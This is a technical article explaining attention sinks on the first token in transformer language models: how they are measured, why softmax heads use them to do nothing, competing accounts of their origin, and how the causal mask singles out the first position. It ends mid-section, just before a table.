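# Attention sinks on the first token and how they depend on positional encoding

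## Attention heads, positional schemes and the sink on the first token

Transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, use attention heads to move information from one place in a text to another. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of a head's weight regardless of what the token means. In most of these models, the sink is the first token of the input. That token may be a stray "The" or a marker with no content, and it often receives more weight than all the other tokens combined.

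Attention sinks matter to engineers who trim a model's memory to cut costs, and to researchers who use attention weights to work out what a head does. Transformers usually represent word order with a positional encoding. Only some of these encodings represent the first position in a distinct way, so it is puzzling that sinks appear under all the common ones.

### What a head computes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each, called the token's embedding. It then keeps one running vector per position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and treats it as a channel between layers. Each layer has an attention block, made up of several heads, and an MLP block, which works on every position separately. Both read the stream and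 add their output to it. Because blocks only add to the stream, what one writes stays there until a later block writes its negative.

Most current models are pre-norm, meaning that each block normalises its input but adds its output to the residual stream unnormalised. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes a block of Llama, Meta's family of open models, as turning H into H + F(RMSNorm(H)), where H is the stream and RMSNorm rescales a vector to a fixed length. A head therefore receives the direction of the stream's vector but not its size. This matters when a few coordinates grow very large, as they do in the massive activations that accompany many sinks.

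Take the normalised vector $x_i$ at position $i$. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The score of position $i$ on position $j$ is the dot product of $i$'s query with $j$'s key, divided by the square root of their dimension $d$. The causal mask then strikes out every position later than $i$, because a model in training to predict the next token must not see it. Softmax turns the surviving scores into weights, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps the weighted sum of values back into the residual stream:

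$$
\text{head}_i = W_O\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l\le i}e^{s_{il}}},\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}
$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ are always positive and add up to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing. Because the scores are exponentiated, a modest lead in score gives a key a large share of the weight. Against 63 other keys with equal scores, a lead of 4.1 gives one key half the weight, and a lead of 6.3 gives it nine tenths. Against a million such keys, half the weight requires a lead of about 14.

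Elhage and colleagues point out that the formula splits into two parts: queries and keys determine which tokens the head attends to, while values and the output matrix determine what it writes from those tokens. The parts are separate enough that one can run an attention-only model once, record all the attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen, which makes the output a linear function of the tokens.

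Position $j$ contributes its attention weight times its value vector, so a large weight on a tiny value contributes little. Suppose a head puts 0.9 on a token whose value vector has length 0.1, and the remaining 0.1 on a token whose value vector has length 1. The contributions have lengths 0.09 and 0.10. A plot of the weights would show the token with weight 0.9 dominating, although it adds slightly less to the sum. Sinks are usually explained on this basis as a no-op, a way for a head to leave the residual stream almost unchanged.

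### Four ways to carry order

The score formula doesn't include position, so two copies of a word with the same vector get the same key and the same score, however far apart they are. Positional schemes differ in where they add position information. In the table, $e_i$ is the embedding of the token at position $i$.

| Scheme | Vector entering the first layer | Score of position $i$ on position $j$ | Example |
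|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | $e_i + p_i$ | $q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d$ | GPT-2 |
| Rotary (RoPE) | $e_i$ | $q_i^{\top}R_{j-i}\,k_j/\sqrt d$ | Llama |
| ALiBi | $e_i$ | $q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d - m\,(i-j)$ | MPT |
| NoPE | $e_i$ | $q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d$ | Kimi K3 |

GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, uses the learned absolute scheme. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes the model's input layer, in which one matrix holds a vector for each token in the vocabulary, another holds a vector $p_i$ for each position up to the maximum length, and the model adds the two vectors. The score formula is unchanged, so position affects the scores only through the residual stream, which also carries it to the values and the MLP blocks. GPT-2 thus has a trained vector, $p_1$, that is used only at the first position.

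Rotary encoding applies position to the queries and keys rather than to the embedding. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) gives the angle for pair $r$ as $10000^{-2(r-1)/d}$ radians per position, so the fastest pair turns a full radian with each token while the slowest barely turns over thousands of tokens. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on position only through the offset $j-i$. Rotation preserves the length of each vector. It is not applied to the values, so it adds no positional information to the vectors that the head combines into its output.

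ALiBi is a cruder scheme that subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from each attention score. The slope $m$ is fixed in advance and differs from head to head. With eight heads, the slopes run from 1/2 down to 1/256, halving each time. In the head with the steepest slope, a token twenty places back loses ten points, which cuts its weight by a factor of about 22,000 relative to an equally good match at the current position. In the head with the gentlest slope, a token has to be 256 places back to lose one point. The first token is always the farthest away, so ALiBi penalises it most, and any sink that forms there has to overcome that penalty.

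NoPE has no positional encoding, so only the causal mask carries order. For years it was used mostly in experiments, but *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes Kimi K3, a model without positional encoding that has 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens. Kimi K3 is not a pure case of NoPE, because 69 of its 93 layers use a linear form of attention with a built-in decay that itself encodes order. Only the other 24 layers compare queries and keys across the whole text.

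### What a sink looks like, and how to count it

An attention map is a table of the weights $A_{ij}$, with a row for each query and a column for each key. The invented map below shows a head with a strong sink.

| | The | cat | sat | on | the | mat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 1.00 | | | | | |
| **cat** | 0.90 | 0.10 | | | | |
| **sat** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.06 | | | |
| **on** | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 | | |
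| **the** | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | |
| **mat** | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A heat map of these weights would show a bright first column and very little else. The other "the", at position 5, gets almost no weight, so the word itself cannot be what attracts it. This input also has no BOS token, the beginning-of-sequence marker that some models place at the first position. Whether a BOS token is present and which token comes first are separate questions, and conflating them causes a good deal of confusion.

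Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, identify the essential property of a sink as the mismatch between how much attention a token receives and how little it contributes to meaning or to the task. High weight alone is not enough, so a name that a head attends to strongly because it answers the question is not a sink.

That mismatch is hard to measure across thousands of heads, so most researchers count weight and leave the judgement about meaning aside. The standard count comes from Gu and colleagues. For each head they average the first column of the map over all $T$ queries, and then take the share of heads whose average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

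$$
\alpha_1=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}A_{i1},\qquad \text{sink rate}=\text{share of heads with }\alpha_1>\epsilon
$$

Gu and colleagues use a threshold of $\epsilon=0.3$ and $T=64$. They write that there is no principled way to find the best threshold, and they chose 0.3 because it is strict enough to be meaningful without being too sensitive to sequence length.

Some sensitivity to length remains, and part of it is plain arithmetic. Consider a head with no preferences at all, which spreads its weight evenly over everything it can see. At position 1 it can see only position 1, so the weight there is 1. At position 2 it gives the first token 1/2, at position 3 it gives 1/3, and so on. The average of the first column is

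$$
\alpha_1=\frac{1}{T}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1T\right)
$$

For 64 tokens this comes to 4.74/64, or about 0.07. For 8 tokens it is 2.72/8, or about 0.34, which is above the 0.3 threshold. A model with no sinks, in which every head attended uniformly, would therefore have a sink rate of zero at 64 tokens and 100% at 8. Uniform attention exceeds the threshold at every length up to nine tokens. At three tokens, even a head that attends only to the current position exceeds it, because the top row alone contributes 1/3.

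The false sinks come from the first few rows, where a query can attend to few tokens besides the first. Rizwan and colleagues therefore leave the first query out of their average, which lowers the uniform baseline to 0.06 at 64 tokens and 0.25 at 8. The correction helps, but 0.25 is still high for a head with no preference. Under the uncorrected formula, a head that spreads its attention evenly averages 0.26 on the first token of a 12-token prompt, which is about the length people type when they want to inspect a head.

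Gu and colleagues averaged over 100 sequences and found that the sink rate in trained models also tends to fall as inputs grow, more noticeably at stricter thresholds. A sink rate is therefore not much use without the input length and threshold. The rate also depends on which layers are counted. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, has a sink rate of 70% at threshold 0.3 and 61% at 0.4 when only the first layer is excluded. Excluding the first eight layers, where sinks are mostly absent, raises the rate at threshold 0.3 to 85%.

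Many papers report the share of total attention that lands on the first token, which can differ from the sink rate. If every head put 0.35 of its attention on that token, the sink rate would be 100% but the share would be only 35%.

### From "null attention" to the streaming experiment

Researchers observed this pattern well before it was called an attention sink. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined the 144 attention heads of BERT, a Google model that reads text in both directions and so has no causal mask. They used 1,000 Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens each. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to [SEP], a marker that separates passages. Each input contains [SEP] twice, so evenly spread attention would have given it about 1/64. The researchers suggested that heads use the marker as a "no-op" when their particular function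 does not apply.

*Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) found that the first token in GPT-2 small received 57% of attention on average, and more than 97% in some heads. Short inputs do not explain this, since the sentences averaged about 28 tokens, a length at which uniform attention would give the first token roughly 14%. Vig and Belinkov called this weight "null attention" and excluded it from their analysis because it interfered with their study of grammar. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports a fairly similar result for the larger GPT2-Medium, where the first token takes 52% of all attention and is the most attended key for 76% of query and head pairs.

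For four years, researchers treated this as a nuisance to filter out. Then Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, named the phenomenon and showed that models depend on it. They wanted to limit the memory a model uses when generating text. The model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and this cache grows with every token. An obvious way to limit its size is to keep only the most recent entries. A model with a cache of 1,024 tokens would then be expected to lose access to earlier text but otherwise work normally.

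Llama-2-13B predicts text much less accurately when the first tokens are dropped from its cache. Xiao and colleagues measured its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, on a book of 65,000 tokens. With only the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache, perplexity was 5158.07. When the cache instead held the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40, even though those four tokens were tens of thousands of words back for most of the test.

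The collapse follows from the softmax normalization. If a sink takes 0.88 of the weight, as in one row of the map above, its key supplies 88% of the denominator. Deleting that key makes every other weight in the row more than eight times as large, so a head that had contributed very little now writes a large mixture of the remaining tokens' values.

Xiao and colleagues repeated the test on four more models, using 400,000 tokens of text and a cache of 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the others. Each column gives the perplexity for a different choice of which tokens the cache keeps.

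| Model | Scheme | Recent tokens only | First token and recent | First four and recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Rotary | 3359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | ALiBi | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | Rotary | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | Rotary | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Losing the first token harms some models much more than others. Llama 2 and MPT become useless, while Falcon and Pythia only get worse. The type of positional encoding does not predict the severity, since Llama 2, Falcon and Pythia all use rotary encoding. MPT relies on the first token even though its encoding, ALiBi, penalises that token for its distance. However, Xiao and colleagues count positions within the cache rather than in the original text, so the penalty on a retained first token never exceeds what a 2,048-token input would impose.

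Xiao and colleagues concluded that the position of the opening tokens matters more than their meaning. When they replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, Llama-2-13B's perplexity was 5.60, nearly as good as with the originals. This is weaker evidence than it would be with other tokens, because line breaks are among the delimiters that can become sinks elsewhere in a text. Gu and colleagues provide better evidence from sequences of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The sink rate on the first token was still 91% in LLaMA3-8B and 75% in Mistral-7B, compared with 99% and 97% on natural text.

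### How common sinks are now

Sinks were close to universal in the open models of 2023 and 2024. Gu and colleagues found a sink rate of 92% in LLaMA2-7B and 77% in GPT2-XL, with little difference between base models and their chat versions. They found sinks even in Pythia-14M, which has only 14 million parameters. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 80% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B form strong sinks. Rizwan and colleagues cite a measurement by Qiu and colleagues on a 15-billion-parameter model, in which the first token received 46.7% of attention on average across layers and 83% in one layer.

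Sink rates vary more among newer models. Park, Choi and Lee (2026), in *ValueDiff*, measured them in eleven such models at the usual threshold of 0.3. The Llama 3 models had rates between 0.86 and 0.90, somewhat below the 99% Gu and colleagues found, though the checkpoints differ and the inputs may too. Qwen3.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had rates near zero, and models such as Qwen3 and Gemma fell in between. The low rates coincide with changes to the attention block, such as a gate on the head's output or normalisation of queries and keys, and not with a new positional scheme.

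In models where sinks persist, they begin at different depths. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) reports them at the first measured layer in Llama 3.1-8B, near layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B, and mainly around layers 3 or 7 in Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3.6-27B, sink-like states can appear, vanish and reappear in later layers.

GPT-OSS has a sink rate near zero, but each of its heads has an extra learned score that enters the softmax alongside the scores for the real tokens and has no position in the text. Heads can put unneeded attention weight there instead of on the first token. The sink rate does not count this weight, so a rate near zero does not show that a model has no sink.

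## How attending to the first token lets a head do nothing

Softmax weights add up to one, so a head that copies a person's name from earlier in the text must still attend to something at the many positions where a name isn't useful. At those positions, it outputs a mixture of values that doesn't help the model.

Shrinking the values of the unwanted tokens would not solve the problem, because a head computes each token's value once, from that token's own state, and uses the same value for every later position. Only the attention weights can vary from one query to the next. The name's value has to be large for the few positions where it is useful, so it is also large for all the others.

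A head can reduce its output by spreading its attention weight evenly, but this only partly works. If 999 value vectors of length 1 pointed in unrelated directions, they would mostly cancel, and their average would have a length of only about 0.03. But values from a real document probably have a good deal in common, and near the start of a text there are too few of them to cancel. It works better to put the weight on a token whose information other positions don't use, because its value can be tiny. If its key also scores highly against almost every query, the token takes up the weight and adds little to the head's output.

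### How high a sink has to score

Suppose a head can attend to 1,000 tokens, and every token except the sink scores 0. To take 90% of the attention weight, the sink needs an exponentiated score of nine times 999, or 8,991, which means a score of about 9.1. With 10,000 tokens, its score must be about 2.3 higher to keep the same share. If the score stayed at 9.1, the share would drop to 47%.

Now let one of the 999 tokens match the query. In the table below, ordinary tokens have values of length 1 and the sink has a value of length 0.05. The last column gives the longest possible output, which the head would reach only if all the values pointed the same way.

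| Score of the matching token | Weight on the match | Weight on the sink | Weight on the rest | Longest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No match | – | 90% | 10% | 0.15 |
| 6.1 (3 below the sink) | 4% | 86% | 10% | 0.18 |
| 9.1 (level with the sink) | 47% | 47% | 5% | 0.55 |
| 12.1 (3 above the sink) | 95% | 5% | under 1% | 0.96 |

The head works like an if-else switch, with the sink's score as the threshold. A matching token that scores well above the threshold gets nearly all the weight, and one that scores well below it gets very little. For example, a token scoring 3 among tokens scoring 0 would get 2% of the weight without a sink, but gets 0.2% with one.

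This works reliably only if the sink scores about the same against every query, since otherwise the threshold would vary from query to query. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* that the queries of all the ordinary tokens give the sink's key nearly identical scores, both in small models trained on an artificial task and in large language models.

### The first token's key and value

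A query's score on a key depends on the lengths of the two vectors and the cosine of the angle between them. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys are much shorter than those of other tokens. The first token still gets high scores because the cosine between its key and the other tokens' queries is large enough to outweigh the key's shortness. For one fixed key to align closely with so many different queries, those queries must share a component in the key's direction.

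Gu and colleagues also found that the first token's values are much shorter than average. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, measured this after applying the output matrix, which better reflects what reaches the residual stream. In the median head of a GPT-2 medium model, the vector that BOS contributes is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. The value of 0.05 in the table above roughly matches this ratio.

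The BOS vector is also the same in every prompt, because the first position can attend only to itself and later text can't change it. Whether a head attends to BOS therefore depends on the current position's query and on how well the other keys match it.

### Heads that switch on and off

Barbero and colleagues found a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to BOS otherwise. In their example, BOS has the smallest value vector of any token in the sentence and the apostrophe has the largest, so the head writes most when the previous token is an apostrophe and least otherwise.

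Whether a head is active can also depend on the type of text. Guo and colleagues describe a head in Llama 2-7B as active on computer code from GitHub, where it attends to a variety of tokens, and dormant on Wikipedia articles, where it attends almost entirely to the first token.

They also reproduced the behaviour in a model with one layer and one head. Each training sequence starts with BOS, followed by characters sampled according to how often each one follows the previous character in Shakespeare. Three common characters ("t", "e" and the space) act as triggers, and the character after a trigger is a copy of the one before the trigger. In the trained model, the MLP block handles the ordinary characters and the head handles the copying. The head attends to the previous character at a trigger and to BOS everywhere else. BOS has the smallest value vector in the sequence. A sink can therefore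 form in a single-layer model, simply because the head is needed at some positions and not at others.

These observations show that a head's attention and output change together. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether individual neurons control this change. They looked in the MLP blocks of GPT-2 medium for neurons whose output, after passing through a later head's query matrix, lines up with that head's key for BOS. Such a neuron should push the query towards BOS and so reduce the head's output. A neuron whose output points the opposite way should increase it.

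Gurnee and colleagues took the highest-scoring neuron in layer 4 and deleted only its contribution to the input of one head in layer 5. They did this only at tokens in the second half of the context, to avoid the artefacts that short contexts produce. At tokens where the neuron had been active, the deletion lowered the head's attention to BOS and increased the norm of the head's output. They call it an attention deactivation neuron and show five more examples of neurons that turn heads off or on. This is direct evidence that the model adjusts a head's output through the sink, though it comes from a few neuron and head pairs in one small model.

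### When a sink is unavoidable

In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) formalized the sum-to-one argument using a task in which a model must output the average of the tokens so far at one marked position, the trigger, and zero at every other position. Each sequence starts with a BOS token that carries no content. Ran-Milo proved that as the error of a one-layer softmax model approaches zero, its attention weight on BOS approaches 1 at every position except the trigger.

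The proof is by contradiction. If ordinary tokens kept a fixed share of the weight at positions where the output must be zero, the value matrix would have to map a whole range of tokens to almost zero. The model could not then reproduce the differences in content between some of those tokens when a trigger follows them, as it is required to do.

For models with several layers, the guarantee is only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. ReLU attention, which replaces the softmax with a function that can output zero for every key, doesn't need a sink. Ran-Milo constructed a ReLU model that solves the task exactly with no weight on BOS.

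The theorem concerns worst-case error over all inputs, whereas language models are trained on average loss and can tolerate some leakage. It explains why a softmax head that is active only part of the time needs a sink. But because it assumes a BOS token that the model can already recognise, it does not explain how a model comes to single out the first position when nothing marks it.

### Most heads with sinks are not idle all the time

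A head whose sink is strong on average may still be useful. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) picked out the heads that looked idle on each prompt in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, and set their outputs to zero. On average, they could remove more than 12% of heads this way while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, within 1% of the original.

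That is far below the sink rates of the Llama 3 models. Part of the gap comes from the threshold, since a head that gives the first token 0.3 of its attention weight has 0.7 left for other tokens. The switching behaviour probably explains much of the rest. The apostrophe head does almost nothing at most positions, but removing it for a whole prompt would also remove what it does after each apostrophe.

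Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared twelve ways of spotting idle heads and found that the average length of a head's output vector worked best for most models. Measuring only attention to the first token missed more than 7% of the idle heads on average. A sink on the first token is the common way for a head to do nothing, but a head can also produce a near-zero output by attending to several tokens with small value vectors.

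### Over-mixing

A head with a specialised job benefits from being able to do nothing, but it is less clear why training produces so many heads that do nothing so much of the time.

Guo and colleagues offer a partial answer based on how training proceeds. They found that large attention weights and small values on the sink reinforce each other. When a head puts weight on the first token at positions where it should write nothing, training tends to shrink that token's value, which makes it less harmful to give the token still more weight. The sink's value shrank steadily through training in both their toy model and OLMo-7B, an open language model. This explains how a weak sink grows into a strong one, but not what the model gains from it.

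Barbero and colleagues argue that attending to the first token protects against over-mixing. Each attention layer moves information between positions, and repeated averaging makes the vectors at different positions more alike. In a simplified attention-only transformer, with no residual connections or MLP blocks, all the vectors converge on their average exponentially fast as layers are added. Long inputs cause a related problem. When a text ends in two copies of the same token, the vectors at the last two positions can become nearly indistinguishable as the preceding text gets longer. Keeping positions distinct therefore requires limiting how much the heads mix information.

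Barbero and colleagues measure mixing by how much the final vector at one position can change when an earlier token changes slightly. They derive an upper bound by adding up every route the change could take through the layers. At each layer, a route either stays at its position through the residual stream or moves to a later position that attends to it. Each move multiplies the route's contribution by the attention weight, summed over heads. More layers and tokens mean more routes, so the bound grows with depth and context length.

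Attention sinks shrink the contribution of every route that carries information between positions. If each head puts 90% of its weight on the first token and scales its other weights down to a tenth, a route with one move between positions contributes a tenth as much, and a route with three moves contributes a thousandth as much. Changes to later tokens also cannot affect the first position, so attending to it passes none of them on.

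The bound is an upper limit on sensitivity, and real models may stay well below it. The derivation also holds the attention weights fixed, although changing a token would normally change them by altering the queries and keys. The bound is mainly useful for predicting that larger models, and models trained on longer contexts, should have stronger sinks.

Barbero and colleagues first tested the idea in Gemma 7B. They changed one word in a paragraph about Shakespeare, calling him the "best" writer in English instead of the "greatest", and tracked how far the change spread to the vectors at other positions, layer by layer. The effect was limited with BOS in place, but without it the same edit changed the other positions much more, and the attention maps of the heads they plotted became smoother.

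Removing BOS can damage a model in other ways, which weakens this test. When Barbero and colleagues trained small models with BOS always as the first token and then removed it, the sink rate fell from 91% to almost zero and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma depends on BOS in the same way, the experiment compares a working model with a broken one. The wider spread fits the over-mixing account, but the damage could also have caused it.

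The evidence is mixed on whether larger models have more attention sinks. In the Llama 3.1 family, Barbero and colleagues found that the sink rate rises from 46% in the 8B model to 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model, using a strict threshold of 0.8. Gu and colleagues compared five model families at the usual threshold of 0.3 and found that larger models tended to have more sinks only in Pythia. The different thresholds may explain some of the disagreement, because LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B both have sink rates of about 92% at 0.3, which leaves little room for the rate to rise with model size.

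Small models can also develop strong sinks. Rizwan and colleagues trained models about ten thousand times smaller than a 15-billion-parameter model. Their standard version put 31.6% of its attention on the first position, about thirty times what an even split would give. In the most affected layer, the share was 63.3%.

Experiments on training sequence length give clearer support. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the sequence length. Models trained on sequences of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, and models trained on longer sequences had many more. All the models reached comparable validation losses, so the short-context models were not simply worse trained.

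*One Token Is Enough* (2026) applies the over-mixing account to diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. In these models, the sink shifts position during generation. Adding a dedicated sink token with a stable position improved performance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. This suggests that models benefit from a reliable place to put spare attention, but it does not show that less mixing is the reason.

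### Short-range dependencies

Sun and colleagues propose a different benefit, that sinks let a head concentrate on local sentence structure even though softmax attention covers the entire text. They observed that, apart from the sink, heads with sinks attend mainly to tokens near the query.

Distant tokens are a problem for such a head because there are so many of them. If ten nearby tokens score 3 and 990 distant ones score 0, the distant tokens together get 83% of the weight. Adding a sink with a score of 9.1 cuts their share to 10%, but it also cuts the nearby tokens' share from 17% to 2%, because a sink scales down all the other weights by the same factor. A sink therefore cannot increase the weight of near tokens relative to distant ones, but it can stop the head from writing an average of the distant text when no nearby token scores highly, so that the head passes on either local information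 or very little.

If this is the benefit, sinks should depend on whether a model has to predict from short contexts. Sun and colleagues tested this by training 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each and changing which positions counted towards the training loss. When only positions 1,024 to 4,096 counted, for example, the model could still attend to the first 1,023 tokens but was not trained to predict them.

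| Positions counted in the loss | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 12.4 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3% | 10.6 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0% | 10.1 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 10.6 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% | 10.0 |

The maximum length made little difference as long as the early positions counted. When they did not count, most of the sinks disappeared, and perplexity stayed about the same in three of the four models. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks are mainly a by-product of training on short contexts.

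### Which account fits better

In both accounts, a sink reduces a head's output when the rest of the text offers nothing useful. Both also fit the finding that sinks largely disappear when each head gets an explicit gate that depends on the current input. They differ on why a smaller output helps. Barbero and colleagues argue that it limits the build-up of mixing across layers, while Sun and colleagues argue that it keeps distant tokens from interfering with local prediction.

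Gu and colleagues found that sinks do not form when each token can attend only to a small window of recent tokens. This fits both explanations, because a small window limits mixing and also removes the distant tokens that a local head would need to suppress.

Barbero and colleagues found that longer training sequences produce more sinks, while Sun and colleagues found almost no change between maximum training lengths of 256 and 4,096 tokens. Differences in setup may explain this. Sun and colleagues used models nearly sixty times larger and trained them on twenty times as much text, and their shortest setting was twice the 128 tokens at which Barbero and colleagues saw almost no sinks. Barbero and colleagues also report that the effect of length eventually saturates, and a large, well-trained model may already have reached that point at 256 tokens.

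Leaving the early positions out of the loss distinguishes the accounts more clearly. Mixing should be worst in long contexts, so a model trained only on late positions should need sinks at least as much as any other. The steep drop in sinks that Sun and colleagues found therefore favours the short-range account. It also counts against the stronger claim by Barbero and colleagues that sinks are necessary for learning from long contexts.

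However, Sun and colleagues measured sinks only on inputs of 64 tokens. Their late-position models never had to predict anything that early in a text, so their heads may behave differently there than they do 3,000 tokens in. There is also some reason for caution because massive activations, which usually accompany sinks, were about ten times larger in the model trained on positions 1,024 to 4,096 than in the baseline. Measuring attention in these models beyond position 1,024 would be a fairer test, because the over-mixing account predicts strong sinks there and the short-range account predicts weak ones.

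## How the causal mask marks out the first position

A head can use the first token as a sink only if that token's key is distinct from all the others. Learned absolute encoding gives the first position its own vector, but rotary encoding, ALiBi and NoPE leave the token's embedding unchanged. Under these three schemes, if a text opens with "The" and the same token occurs again at position 5, the two copies start out identical, yet only the first becomes a sink a few layers later.

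The causal mask alone is enough to distinguish the first position from later ones. The first token can attend only to itself, so every head at that position outputs the token's value vector. Heads at every later position can attend to at least two tokens and output a weighted average of their value vectors.

Sun and colleagues point out that queries and keys drop out of the calculation at the first position. The whole attention block reduces to one fixed matrix, which is the same for every prompt:

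$$
\text{attention output at position 1}=\Big(\sum_{h}W_O^{(h)}W_V^{(h)}\Big)x_1
$$

Here $h$ runs over the heads in the layer, and $W_V^{(h)}$ is the matrix that produces a head's values.

### What averaging does to a vector

*What Makes Position Zero Special?*, by Peng, Li and colleagues, includes a model of how averaging changes the length of a head's output. In the model, every value vector has length 1 and makes the same angle with a common direction, so the vectors lie on a cone. If $a$ is the cosine of that angle, each vector has a shared part of length $a$ along the common direction and an individual part of length $\sqrt{1-a^2}$ that points randomly at right angles to it. The individual parts of two different vectors are unrelated, so the expected dot product of the vectors is $a^2$.

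If the head gives the tokens weights $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the expected squared length of its output $c$ is

$$
\mathbb{E}\,\lVert c\rVert^2=\sum_i p_i^2+a^2\sum_{i\neq j}p_ip_j=a^2+(1-a^2)\sum_i p_i^2
$$

The second step relies on the attention weights adding up to one, which means that any average keeps the shared part at full length. The individual parts partly cancel, and they cancel more when the weights are more even.

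If $a^2=0.5$, the expected squared length at position 1 is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, because the only weight is 1. For a head that attends evenly to 16 tokens, the squared weights sum to 1/16, so the expected squared length is 0.5 + 0.5/16, or about 0.53. The difference is much smaller when the head concentrates its attention. If it puts 0.9 of its weight on one of the 16 tokens and splits the rest evenly, the expected squared length is about 0.91.

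Peng and colleagues also measured the length of the first attention block's output in Llama-3.1-8B, using text without a BOS token. The table compares their measurements with the model. The third column shows each squared length divided by the value at position 1.

| Position | Measured length | Squared, relative to position 1 | Model with even attention, $a^2=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
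| 2 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 17 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 65 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

The fit is better than expected from such a crude model, given that 0.5 is only an illustrative value and the measurements combine all the heads. At first, the measured lengths fall more slowly than the model predicts, perhaps because heads at position 2 attend more to one of their two tokens than to the other.

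The length of the attention output can't be the whole signal. In Llama-3.2-1B, this length is 1.04 at position 1 and 1.03 at position 2. The sum of the token's embedding and the attention output is also normalised before it reaches the MLP block, so a longer attention output matters only because it changes the sum's direction.

Peng and colleagues argue that the first position's output also keeps a more consistent direction because no other tokens dilute it, but their formula doesn't support this. Averaging shrinks the individual parts, so with $a^2=0.5$ an equally weighted average of 16 tokens has a cosine of about 0.97 with the common direction, while the first token's output has a cosine of only 0.71. In the model, the first position is distinctive because it keeps an individual part that later positions mostly lose.

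Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, measured something close to this individual part. They fed Llama-2-7B sequences of random tokens and recorded how much each coordinate of the averaged values varied between sequences in the layer just before the sink appears. The variation was by far the largest at the first position and dropped sharply after it. The same pattern exists before training. According to *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), the variance in a randomly initialised model falls in inverse proportion to position, as the formula gives for the individual part under even attention. The first position therefore already differs from the others in an untrained model, and training can build on that difference.

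### A circuit two layers deep

Peng and colleagues traced how Llama-3.1-8B forms a sink at the first position when the text has no BOS token. The mechanism, which they call the P0-Sink Circuit because they count positions from 0, spans the model's first two layers. The causal mask lets the first position attend only to itself, so attention mixes in nothing from other tokens. The MLP blocks convert this unmixed state into a very long vector with a nearly fixed direction. After two layers, the first-position vectors from 1,024 different texts all pointed in almost the same direction, whatever the first token was.

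Most of the processing that distinguishes the first position happens early in the model. When the researchers subtracted the output of head 29 in the first layer, which obscures the pattern, the input weights of the first MLP block already grouped the first-position states together. Without that subtraction, the groups were clear by the second MLP block. These observations show where the difference becomes visible, but they don't establish that the unmixed output causes the sink.

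### Forcing another position to attend only to itself

If the unmixed output causes the sink, a token in the middle of a text should also become a sink when its output is left unmixed. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues tested this in five models that use rotary encoding (*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, 2026). In 100 Wikipedia sequences of 64 tokens, without a BOS token, they forced the token at position 16 to attend only to itself in every layer, while other tokens attended as usual. The table gives sink rates at the usual threshold of 0.3.

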